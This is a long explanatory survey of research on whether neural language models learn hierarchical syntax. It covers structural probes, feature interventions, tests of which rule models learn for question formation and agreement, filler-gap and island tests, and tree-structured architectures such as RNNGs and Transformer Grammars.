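A chatbot can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps and then reading them. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey of such proofs, a transformer with unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. Pencil and paper help a person work out a complicated sentence in a similar way.

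### How deep human sentences go

The limits matter less if sentences never nest very deeply. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that transformers can process brackets nested to a maximum depth D, and described two ways to do it.

With hard attention, D + 1 layers are enough. In the first layer, the network pairs each innermost opening bracket with its closing bracket and marks both as matched. The next layer skips those pairs, so the brackets around them become the innermost, and so on outward.

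With soft attention, two layers are enough for any fixed D. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer uses these depths to find the most recent unclosed bracket, whose type the next closing bracket must match.

Both methods need numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the string, and both depend on how the network encodes positions. When Yao and colleagues trained transformers on bracket strings, those with the usual encodings, including the sine and cosine patterns of the original transformer, didn't generalize well to strings longer than those in training. Those with a simpler encoding, the position divided by the length of the string, were nearly perfectly accurate. So a network can be capable of a computation and still fail to learn a general version of it.

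People find nesting difficult when one clause interrupts another, which is called center-embedding. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analyzed 119 genuine examples of multiple center-embedding from seven European languages. The greatest depth in writing was three, and even two levels almost never occurred in speech. Sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt," which linguists have long used as examples, didn't occur. The hard-attention method needs four layers to handle a depth of three, and the original transformer had six.

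Clauses can be nested more deeply at the end of a sentence, as in "This is the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat." *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports that grammar sets no limit on this depth, although each further level, down to the fourth or fifth, is about seven times rarer than the one before. These sentences require less memory because every earlier subject already has its verb when a new clause begins.

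Generative linguists have long answered such counts by distinguishing competence, the grammar a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with it. In their view, English grammar allows center-embedding to any depth, and limited memory explains why people stop at two or three levels. A network built for depth three would then match human performance but lack human competence.

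Counts of real sentences can't settle this, but people and transformers may have trouble with nesting for similar reasons. Hahn compares self-attention with a psychological theory in which readers retrieve earlier parts of a sentence from memory as they reach each word. Such a reader can't count brackets either, so the theory predicts that center-embedding will be hard.

### Agreement in trained models

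None of these proofs establishes what a model learns from ordinary text. The simplest evidence of this comes from minimal pairs. Futrell and Mahowald present GPT-2's results on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" in two ways, comparing two verbs after the same subject and two subjects before the same verb.

| Comparison | Singular | Plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same subject: the right verb is more probable than the wrong one | 79% | 100% |
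| Same verb: it is more probable after the right subject than after the wrong one | 100% | 95% |

People produce the right verb in such sentences 85 percent of the time. GPT-2 averaged about 90 percent in the first row, which is roughly as good, although choosing the more probable of two verbs isn't quite the same task as producing one.

The second row helps explain the 79 percent. In about a fifth of the sentences with a singular subject, GPT-2 gave "are" a higher probability than "is." But "is" was always more probable with a singular subject than with a plural one. The subject therefore affected GPT-2's predictions even when the wrong verb was more probable, so the mistakes look more like a general bias toward "are" than a failure to take "key" into account.

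These sentences rule out the strategy of agreeing with the nearest noun, but not that of agreeing with the first noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are," the first noun is also the center of the subject. "Near the cabinets, the key is" would separate the two strategies. (Question formation raises a similar problem.)

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that people who make agreement errors still have an error-free competence, whereas a network has only its performance, which contains errors. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers never observe competence in people either, but infer it from what people say and judge. They add that researchers can make a similar distinction in a network, between the information its embeddings contain and how well another component extracts it.

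### Finding trees in the numbers

To look for that information, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts a linguistic property from a model's internal lists of numbers. The best-known probe for sentence structure comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It looks for dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on and have no separate nodes for phrases:

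```
are
├── keys
│   ├── the
│   └── to
│       └── cabinet
│           └── the
└── on
    └── table
        └── the
```

A tree is a set of links and a transformer has only lists of numbers, but distance can be measured in both. The tree distance d between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Are" and "keys" are one link apart, while "are" and "cabinet" are three links apart even though they are neighbors in the sentence. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that each set of distances corresponds to exactly one undirected tree, so the distances contain the whole tree except for the direction of its links.

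If the distances between a model's lists matched the tree distances, the lists would contain the tree. They can't match directly, because the lists also contain information about meaning and much else. The probe therefore first multiplies each list h by a matrix B, which can keep the relevant information and discard the rest. It then takes the squared distance between the results:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

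Squaring the distances makes it possible to represent branching. "Keys" has three neighbors in the tree ("the," "to" and "are"), each one link from "keys" and two links from the others. If "keys" is at (0, 0, 0) and its neighbors are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each neighbor is at a squared distance of 1 from "keys" and 1 + 1 = 2 from the others. The same method works for any tree if each further link goes in a new direction at right angles to the rest. Ordinary distances can't match these three neighbors, because two points that are 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from each other must be on opposite sides of it, and a third point can't be opposite both.

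The probe learns B from sentences whose trees people have already drawn. Training reduces the average mismatch over all pairs of words, which *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) writes for a sentence of s words as

mismatch = (1/s²) · Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|, summed over all pairs i, j

The language model stays unchanged. To draw the tree of a new sentence, the program computes the distance between every pair of words and links the closest words until all of them are connected without loops.

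Hewitt and Manning used this method to recover 79.8 percent of the links from a middle layer of the smaller version of BERT and 82.5 percent from the larger one, according to the website Oliver's Notes. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows that the probe fails on word lists that contain no information about context, so the trees must depend on what the network adds to the words.

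Syntax is usually easiest to extract from a transformer's middle layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) follows the syntax tree through successive layers to find out where its parts form.

### Control tasks

Probes and parsers both learn from human-drawn trees. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) observes that they differ mainly in the researcher's intention. A powerful enough probe could learn grammar from its own training examples and produce trees that the language model never represented.

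John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe succeeds by memorizing. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label, perhaps 7 for "cabinet" and 3 for "keys," and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels didn't exist when the language model was trained, so the probe has to memorize them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity. A score of 97 percent on parts of speech would be little evidence about the model if the probe also scored 92 percent on arbitrary labels, but much better evidence if it scored only 60 percent on them. Hewitt and Manning's probe has little room for memorization because it can only multiply by a single matrix.

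Even high selectivity wouldn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can recover information that has no effect on the model's output.

### Where the trees go wrong

About a fifth of the recovered links differ from the human-drawn trees, and some are errors no linguist would make. Hewitt's post shows sentences in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all of them, even when the verb had the wrong form, but it also linked "the" to a verb.

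Errors like this change which words form a phrase. In a dependency tree, a phrase consists of a word and everything below it. In the tree above, the phrase headed by "keys" is "the keys to the cabinet," which "they" can replace. If "the" is attached to "are" instead, the phrase is only "keys to the cabinet." Replacing that with "they" gives the ungrammatical "the they are on the table," so people don't treat it as a complete noun phrase.

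The distances also omit some of the information in a linguist's tree. They don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) points out. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for this, in which the squared length of a word's transformed list matches its depth in the tree. The distances don't distinguish a subject from an object either. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this with polar coordinates, which combine a distance with an angle.

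Linguists disagree about the direction of some dependencies. In the tree above, "cabinet" depends on "to," but in Universal Dependencies, "to" depends on "cabinet." A probe that matched the Universal Dependencies analysis would be scored as wrong against the tree above.

### Changing a feature inside the model

To learn whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did this for number, gender and tense in two models with 8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on text that was more than 90 percent English, and Aya 23 was designed for 23 languages.

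They first broke down the models' internal lists with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list x as a sum of a few features:

x = b + Σ fᵢ · vᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of possible lists, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. Most features have an fᵢ of zero at any one time. The constant b is the same for every list, and ε is what the sum does not capture. Features are often easier to interpret than individual numbers in the original list. Some features became active on plural nouns in many languages, and others on the past tense.

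For each language, Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to detect grammatical properties and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3's probes to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent.

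Besides these tests of the probes, Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the models' own output. They used pairs such as "The parents near the cars were" and "The parent near the cars was," in English, French, German and Turkish. While the model translated a sentence, they set one feature to a multiple of the highest value it normally reached and changed nothing else. Activating the same plural feature could make the model use plural verbs in different languages. Changing one feature often switched the number, gender or tense of a translation and rarely affected the other two properties.

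The method had limits. For some properties, a single feature was often not enough. The researchers chose the features by hand and had to adjust their values for each property and language. Those values were usually far higher than any that occur naturally, and extreme ones could make the model repeat a word endlessly. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, so a successful probe isn't reliable evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

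Even so, this is better evidence than a probe alone can give. It shows that a general notion of "plural," not tied to English words, helps to determine the verb. In the worked example, that notion corresponds to the values, 1 for "keys" and −1 for "cabinet." The experiment doesn't test the other half of the calculation, in which the model identifies "cabinet" as inside a prepositional phrase and gives it little weight. To test that, researchers would have to change how the model represents the phrase without changing whether it represents each noun as singular or plural. Causal studies of questions, in which a word like "what" must be linked to its gap, come closer to this.

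In their 2026 reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald conclude from the combined evidence of behavior, probes and interventions that language models represent hierarchical structure. They concede that the models' implicit trees can be wrong and don't always generalize as people would. They claim that models have the kinds of structure linguists describe, in an unexpected geometric form, but not that the models confirm any particular theory of syntax. The evidence for Merge in particular is weak. The best-known probe recovers links between words, which a network can represent without forming a unit for the phrase.

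## Which rule a model learns when the data fit several

A network can represent the phrases of a sentence and still learn rules that ignore them. To find out which kind of rule a network tends to learn, researchers train it on data that fit both a rule about phrases and a rule about word order, then test it on sentences where the two rules give different results. Because both rules fit the training data, the test results reveal the network's inductive bias.

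### Questions with two possible rules

The usual test is whether a model forms English yes/no questions by moving the first auxiliary (a verb like "is," "can" or "does") or the main clause's auxiliary. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained recurrent networks on a miniature version of English with a 66-word vocabulary. The networks learned to copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end.

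During training, the networks copied statements with a relative clause in the subject, such as "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak," but never turned one into a question. The two rules turn such statements into different questions, one beginning with "can" and the other with "will" in this example. After training, McCoy and colleagues had the networks turn such statements into questions and checked the first word of each.

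They tried six designs and trained 100 copies of each from different random starting weights. Only one design, a type of recurrent network called a GRU with attention added, strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU chose the first auxiliary nearly every time. So did most LSTMs, although one LSTM with attention was almost perfect, which shows that the starting weights can matter a lot.

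Agreement made networks of all six designs more likely to learn the structural rule. One version of the language used "can," "could," "will" and "would," which have the same form after any subject. The other used "do," "don't," "does" and "doesn't," which must agree with the subject even when another noun is closer. Networks trained on the second version chose the main auxiliary more often, even though the test excluded questions that agreement alone could settle.

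McCoy and colleagues also trained probes on the networks' internal vectors. The probes could identify the main auxiliary in all the GRU and LSTM designs, including those that moved the wrong auxiliary. The networks that moved the wrong one had the information that the structural rule requires, but had learned a rule that didn't use it.

A network might also pick the right auxiliary for reasons unrelated to phrases, so *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) added another task, changing the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims," because the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra." A network that makes verbs agree with the most recent noun will write "swim" instead. The training sentences again fit both rules. Every network that read the words in order made the verb agree with the most recent noun, including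 those that had preferred the main auxiliary in questions.

The only network that followed the structural rule in both tasks had trees built into its design. It combined words into phrases according to a tree that the researchers supplied, and produced its answer along another tree. The table shows how often several versions of the GRU, all without attention, followed the structural rule.

| Version of the GRU | Questions | Tense |
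| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads words in order | 1% | 4% |
| Reads words in order, with brackets around the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with the same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped, with the correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Marking the phrases in the text wasn't enough, and neither was a tree-structured network with the wrong trees. But the successful network had only a soft bias, since it learned the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training questions required it. It also had more help than a child gets, because it received the correct tree for every sentence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children might work out the trees from intonation or meaning before they learn to form questions.

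Transformers initially seemed to learn the same kind of rule as other networks that read words in order. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that they had a strong bias toward the word-order rules, although they did better than the other models on sentences like those in training. The paper attributes transformers' success on other grammar tests to very large training sets.

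### Training past the usual stopping point

Researchers often stop training a network once it no longer improves on new sentences of the types it was trained on. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead trained for 300,000 steps on the question and tense data from 2020. Average accuracy on the critical questions was below 40 percent at the usual stopping point but later rose to nearly 90 percent. On tense, it rose from under 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. The team calls this late improvement structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data.

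Transformers with a medium number of layers usually switched to the structural rule, whereas very shallow and very deep ones seldom did. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree could approximate each network's internal computation, and found that networks of the best depth were the most tree-like. In every network, including those that failed the test, the closest tree grew more like the correct one during training. As with the recurrent networks of 2018, a network could have much of the structure and still follow the wrong rule.

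These sentences all came from small artificial grammars. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 8.5 million words of real speech to children. The networks learned to predict the next word fairly well, with a perplexity of about 20, compared with 24 for a program that counted sequences of up to five words. The researchers then had the networks rank six versions of the question corresponding to "The dog who has seen a boy did try."

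The correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often preferred questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copy the first auxiliary to the front and delete the main one. Two of the six versions fit a purely structural rule, so random choice would have favored one of them 33 percent of the time. The LSTMs favored one 26 percent of the time and the transformers 27 percent.

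In another experiment, the networks learned from 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the transcripts. They almost always began ordinary questions with the right word, but on the critical questions their answers fit the first-auxiliary rule better than the structural one. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually followed a rule about particular words, putting the same one first wherever it stood in the statement. Neither side of the debate had paid much attention to this kind of rule.

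Yedetore and colleagues take this as evidence that learners need a bias toward hierarchical structure. They acknowledge that a general-purpose learner they did not test might succeed, or that children may rely on information that transcripts leave out. Their work appeared a few months before the discovery of structural grokking, so they did not design it to detect a change of rule late in training.

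### What the network has to predict

Murty and colleagues had changed both the length of training and the training objective. Earlier researchers gave a network the statement and counted only its errors on the question, whereas Murty and colleagues trained their transformers as language models, which also have to predict every word of the statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, separated the two changes by comparing five training objectives on the same data.

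Of the training objectives compared, only language modeling consistently led networks to learn the structural rule across five tasks, which included German questions and English passives. Its accuracy on English questions averaged about 75 percent, though some runs reached 100 percent and others scored much lower. Networks trained for just as many steps with other objectives mostly failed, so long training was not enough. The next-best objective also had the network process the statement from left to right, but trained it only on its errors in the question. It matched language modeling on German questions and passives, but reached at most 60 percent on English questions.

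The result doesn't require a transformer either. A GRU trained as a language model also learned the main-auxiliary rule, while one trained only to produce the question did not. So the training objective had contributed to failures that people had attributed to the recurrent networks' architecture.

Ahuja and colleagues suspect that using phrases makes the whole set of predictions simpler, even if the first-auxiliary rule is simpler for questions alone. For example, to predict the statement "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", a network has to learn that "do" can follow "fly" and "does" can't, because the subject is "the newts". If it has learned to identify subjects, it already has most of what it needs for the main-auxiliary rule.

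They also looked for both rules inside a single transformer by switching off some of its attention heads. When the full network got 30 percent of the critical questions right, one set of heads got all of them right, while another got none right but still handled ordinary questions perfectly. Both sets remained for the rest of training, even as the full network moved toward the structural rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule, no set of heads for the first-auxiliary rule formed. Long training on ambiguous data thus seems to change how much the network relies on each rule without removing either.

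### The Bayesian account

To explain why predicting whole sentences favors phrases, Ahuja and colleagues compared the transformers with an ideal learner that weighs how well a grammar fits the data against how simple it is:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) · P(grammar)

The last factor, the prior, is higher for simpler grammars. In their version, each extra category or rule at least halves it.

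They applied this to subject-verb agreement, reducing sentences to patterns such as "determiner, singular noun, verb." A phrase grammar made verbs agree with their subjects, and a word-order grammar made them agree with the most recent noun. Each grammar had to cover 180 patterns, which took 38 rules for the phrase grammar and 63 for the word-order grammar. A phrase grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use that description for both subjects and objects, but a grammar that builds sentences strictly from left to right has to repeat many of its rules.

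The comparison used the 120 patterns that both grammars allow, and a smaller set of 12 patterns that simpler versions of both allow. It also included a list that stores every pattern and a grammar that lets any category follow any other. The values are logarithms, so the number closest to zero is best.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
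| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrases | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word order | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Memorized list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Anything goes | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the phrase grammar scores 23 worse than the word-order grammar on fit but 252 better on simplicity. With only 12 patterns, the data vary too little to justify either grammar, and the grammar that allows anything has the best overall score.

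The transformers behaved much like this ideal learner. Those trained on 50,000 sentences with 120 patterns made nearly every main verb agree with its subject. Those trained on the same number of sentences but only 12 patterns did so about half the time, so they had no preference between the rules. The difference therefore came from the variety of patterns.

This explanation is plausible, but only two datasets and one task support it. Ahuja and colleagues describe the match as a correlation and don't claim that the transformers contain the winning grammar. The results on real speech to children are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, whose method Ahuja and colleagues borrowed, had found that a phrase grammar is the better explanation of such speech too. Yet Yedetore and colleagues' networks, trained on it to predict the next word, leaned toward a rule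 based on word order. One possible reason is that Perfors and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, whereas the networks had to learn parts of speech from the data.

Futrell and Mahowald cite Ahuja and colleagues' work as evidence that a more realistic objective, next-word prediction, guides a model to the structural rule. That is true of the artificial data, but Yedetore and colleagues used the same objective on much more realistic data and got the opposite result. Next-word prediction alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the structural rule.

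### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "I know what the dog chased yesterday," the word "what" is understood as the object of "chased." Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "chased" the gap. The link between them is a filler-gap dependency, and each needs the other. Researchers test whether a model has learned this by crossing the presence of a filler with the presence of a gap (an asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence):

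| | Gap | No gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filler | I know what the dog chased yesterday. | *I know what the dog chased the cat yesterday. |
| No filler | *I know that the dog chased yesterday. | I know that the dog chased the cat yesterday. |

They measure the surprisal S of the word or phrase after the verb. Surprisal is −log₂ of its probability, the same quantity as the training error. According to *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019), a model that has learned the dependency should find "yesterday" less surprising after "what … chased" than after "that … chased," and "the cat" more surprising. Adding the two differences gives a single score:

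score = [S(gap, no filler) − S(gap, filler)] + [S(no gap, filler) − S(no gap, no filler)]

Suppose "yesterday" has a surprisal of 12 bits without the filler and 5 with it, and "the cat" has 4 without the filler and 9 with it. The score is then (12 − 5) + (9 − 4) = 12 bits. Each difference compares the same words after "what" and after "that," so it doesn't matter that "yesterday" may be more common than "the cat."

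A gap can be far from its filler but not inside an island. Relative clauses are islands, so English speakers reject "I know what the dog that chased barked," where "what" is meant to be the object of "chased." The sentences children hear fit a simple rule that allows gaps anywhere after a filler, and nobody tells children about the exceptions. Still, Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which children as young as three were sensitive to some islands.

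Inside an island, the filler should no longer make a gap more likely, so the score should fall toward zero. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox and colleagues, 2018) adds that a score that shrinks without reaching zero would still match human judgments, because people don't always rule out such gaps completely. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports that the LSTMs in that study respected some islands, including clauses with question words and adjuncts such as "after seeing Jack." It also reports Chowdhury and Zamparelli's objection that factors other than grammar could produce the same effect.

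In 2024, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy extended the tests to transformers and more types of islands. According to Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, the models performed well on a range of English dependencies and islands, which challenges the claim that learners need innate constraints for them. The transformer has no built-in island constraints, so the models must have learned these patterns from text. But GPT-2, one of the models in the study, was trained on about 8 billion tokens, which *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) equates with 730 years of human experience.

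### Exceptions to islands

Some sentences with a gap inside an island are grammatical. In "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon," one gap follows "about" and another follows "amuse." The first gap is inside the subject, which is an island, and the second gap is what makes it acceptable. Linguists call the first a parasitic gap. Such sentences are rare, so they are a harder test of what a model can learn from text.

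Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir used them in 2024 to challenge Wilcox and colleagues' conclusion. They also tested across-the-board movement, in which one filler goes with a gap in each of two joined clauses, as in the earlier example of what the guy broke and the mechanic fixed. The models did poorly on both constructions.

The parasitic gap test used 8,064 sets of sentences. One grammatical example is "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon." Adding "you" after "annoy" fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

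The strict criterion requires "soon" to be more probable than "you" after "annoy," and GPT-2 met it in 5.6 percent of the sets. The lenient criterion requires only that "who" shift the model's preference toward the gap, compared with a matching pair with "that" in its place, and GPT-2 met it in 68.8 percent. Lan and colleagues took the failures as support for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

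The failures don't show that networks can't represent these patterns. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports that models trained on small collections of text struggled only when the text had too few examples of the constructions. The models seem to lack a bias that would lead them to generalize from ordinary questions to the rarer sentences.

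Pistotti and colleagues blame the test sentences for part of the failure. "John's talking to" can also be read as "John is talking to," which changes the sentence's structure, and phrases such as "Bob's decision to dance with" are complicated for reasons unrelated to gaps. Removing the ambiguous sentences raised GPT-2's results only slightly, to 7.0 percent on the strict criterion and 72.9 percent on the lenient one. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten new sets with simpler subjects, such as "the story about," and checked them by hand. GPT-2 scored 60 percent on the strict criterion and 80 percent on the lenient one with these sets.

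Ten sets are too few to support a strong conclusion. If GPT-2's true success rate on the lenient criterion were still 69 percent, it would get at least eight out of ten right about a third of the time. The jump from 6 to 60 percent on the strict criterion is too large to be luck, but the new sentences also used names such as "Anna" in place of "you." A name is usually much less probable than "you" after a verb like "annoy," so "soon" could more easily be the more probable word whether or not GPT-2 had learned anything about gaps. This does not affect the lenient criterion, because the name appears in both halves of the comparison, and the improvement on that criterion was small.

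Larger models do better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judged English parasitic gaps nearly perfectly and also did well in Norwegian. A transformer can evidently acquire the pattern without built-in grammar. We can infer little about children from this, since GPT-4 learned from far more words than any child hears.

Ziv and colleagues, including Lan, Chemla and Katzir, treat a language model as a stand-in for a learner without strong linguistic biases. If a model trained on as much language as a child hears prefers the grammatical sentence, they take this as a reason to think such a learner could acquire the rule, even if the model is nothing like a child. They tested eight models, up to a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 trained on some 9 trillion tokens of text, and concluded that the phenomena they examined do not support the idea that such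 a learner could acquire the rules. Their criterion was generous, since a model passed if it preferred the grammatical sentence by any margin.

### One mechanism for several constructions

Surprisal shows what a model predicts but not how it makes the prediction. A model could handle questions, relative clauses and other filler-gap constructions with one general mechanism, as most linguistic theories would suggest, or it could learn each separately. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure* tested these possibilities on seven English constructions by changing the numbers that Pythia, a family of open models, computes internally.

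The method uses two sentences that differ in whether they have a filler. After "I know who the man liked," the sentence can end, but after "I know that the man liked," it needs an object such as "him." If s is the model's list at some position in the first sentence and b is its list at the same position in the second, the intervention replaces b with

b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here a is a direction in the space of possible lists. The intervention copies the information along a from one sentence's list, s, to the other's, b, and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if a = (1, 0), s = (0.9, 3) and b = (0.2, 5), the new list is (0.9, 5). Training keeps the model's weights fixed and finds the direction that best makes the model predict that the second sentence will end after "liked."

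Boguraev and colleagues then used directions learned on some constructions to change the model's predictions for others. For example, a direction learned from "I know who the man liked" might make the model treat "It was clear that the man liked" as if it were "It was the boy that the man liked." These transfers worked significantly better than transfers to subject-verb agreement or to a control task with the same possible endings but no filler. Results were similar across three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

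This sharing is better evidence for a general rule than correct predictions are, and the models learned it without being told to treat the constructions alike. But embedded questions and relative clauses shared less with the other constructions, and transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, which shouldn't matter if the rule is purely structural. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) had found little sharing in LSTMs. Extra training on one construction did not improve their predictions for others, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026).

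The experiments didn't test islands or parasitic gaps, so they don't show whether the shared mechanism includes the limits on where gaps can occur. They compared dependencies inside one clause with dependencies that cross into another, as in "I know who the woman said the man liked." Linguists treat both as the same dependency, but the mechanism Boguraev and colleagues found for one did not seem to carry over to the other.

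## Building grammatical structure into the model

McCoy and colleagues trained networks on ambiguous sentences, and only the one with parse trees built into its design learned rules about phrases in both tasks. Networks of this kind are older than the transformer, and researchers have since found less restrictive ways to give a model the structure that generative linguists describe. Some limit what the model can compute, while others only change what it learns first. If these methods let a model learn grammar from much less text, a bias toward phrases would probably help a child too.

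### Computing along a parse tree

In 2011 and 2013, Richard Socher and colleagues published networks that work through a sentence's tree from the bottom up. The simplest kind takes the lists of numbers for two neighboring parts and computes one list for the phrase they form:

phrase = tanh(W · (left, right) + b)

Here (left, right) means the two lists joined end to end, W and b are numbers the network learns, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. For "to the cabinet," the network first combines "the" with "cabinet," then combines "to" with the result. It uses the same W at every step, so it can process a tree of any depth. This operation is close to Merge, except that Merge keeps the parts intact.

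Socher's group used such networks to parse sentences, detect paraphrases and judge whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) lists the 2013 parser's score on the newspaper treebank as 90.4, about the same as the Berkeley Parser's. According to the paper, all earlier networks of this type could only analyze existing sentences, not generate new ones.

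### Writing a sentence together with its tree

Their own design, the recurrent neural network grammar, generates a sentence and its tree at the same time. At each step it can open a phrase, write a word, or close the most recent phrase that is still open, and a neural network assigns a probability to each permitted action. The table shows the actions for "The owner of cats sleeps," with a slightly simplified tree. S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase. The last column shows the stack, the list of items the network is working on. A parenthesis marks a phrase that is still open.

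| Step | Action | Stack afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open S | (S |
| 2 | Open NP | (S (NP |
| 3 | Write "the" | (S (NP the |
| 4 | Write "owner" | (S (NP the owner |
| 5 | Open PP | (S (NP the owner (PP |
| 6 | Write "of" | (S (NP the owner (PP of |
| 7 | Write "cats" | (S (NP the owner (PP of cats |
| 8 | Close PP | (S (NP the owner PP |
| 9 | Close NP | (S NP |
| 10 | Open VP | (S NP (VP |
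| 11 | Write "sleeps" | (S NP (VP sleeps |
| 12 | Close VP | (S NP VP |
| 13 | Close S | S |

At step 9 the network replaces the whole subject with a single list of numbers, which it computes by reading the phrase's label and parts in both directions. When it chooses the verb, the stack holds the subject as one item, with no separate entry for "cats." This design favors agreement with the subject but doesn't guarantee it, because the network also keeps a record of all the words so far, including "cats."

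Multiplying the probabilities of the actions gives the probability of the sentence with one particular tree. A sentence's total probability is the sum over all its trees. Suppose the two trees for "pancakes or bacon and eggs" have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001. The phrase then has a probability of 0.0004, and the first reading is three times as likely as the second, a comparison that a hand-written grammar did not provide.

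Longer sentences have far too many trees to add up, so Dyer and colleagues estimate the sum from trees that a separate parser proposes:

P(sentence) ≈ average of P(sentence, tree) / Q(tree)

Q is the probability that the parser proposes that tree. If the parser proposed the two breakfast trees equally often, the samples would be 0.0003/0.5 = 0.0006 and 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, which average 0.0004, the correct value.

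After training on less than a million words of English, the grammar had a perplexity of 105.2, compared with 113.4 for an LSTM. In Chinese the difference was larger, 148.5 against 207.3. These figures were corrected after a bug was found in the original program, which dropped the last part of every phrase, such as "cat" in "the hungry cat." Fixing the bug improved parsing in both languages and perplexity in Chinese, but the English perplexity had been slightly better before the fix, at 102.4, so a model can evidently predict English words fairly well from badly built phrases.

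### Phrases inside a transformer

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, brought this idea to the transformer by writing the tree into the text:

```
(S (NP the owner (PP of cats PP) NP) (VP sleeps VP) S)
```

The model predicts each labeled bracket as a token, and its attention is restricted in two ways. At a closing bracket, it can draw only on the parts of that phrase, which it condenses into one list. Later positions can draw on that list but not on the parts. (The model processes each closing bracket twice, once to build the phrase and once to make the next prediction.) At "sleeps," the model can get information about "cats" only through the list for the whole subject. An ordinary transformer does not build a separate list for each phrase.

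Sartran and colleagues also trained a transformer on the bracketed text with ordinary attention, to separate the effect of the brackets from the effect of restricted attention. All the models had 252 million parameters and learned from about 40 million words. The syntax score is the average percentage correct on the SyntaxGym tests, and the figures are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Syntax score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
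| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Words and brackets, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

Making the model predict the brackets accounted for 10.7 of the 13 points of improvement in syntax. Forcing it to build phrases added only 2.3 and made predictions in whole documents worse, because the model could then access each earlier sentence only as a single vector. Predictions worsened most for rare words and for words that had appeared in an earlier sentence, which an ordinary transformer can copy.

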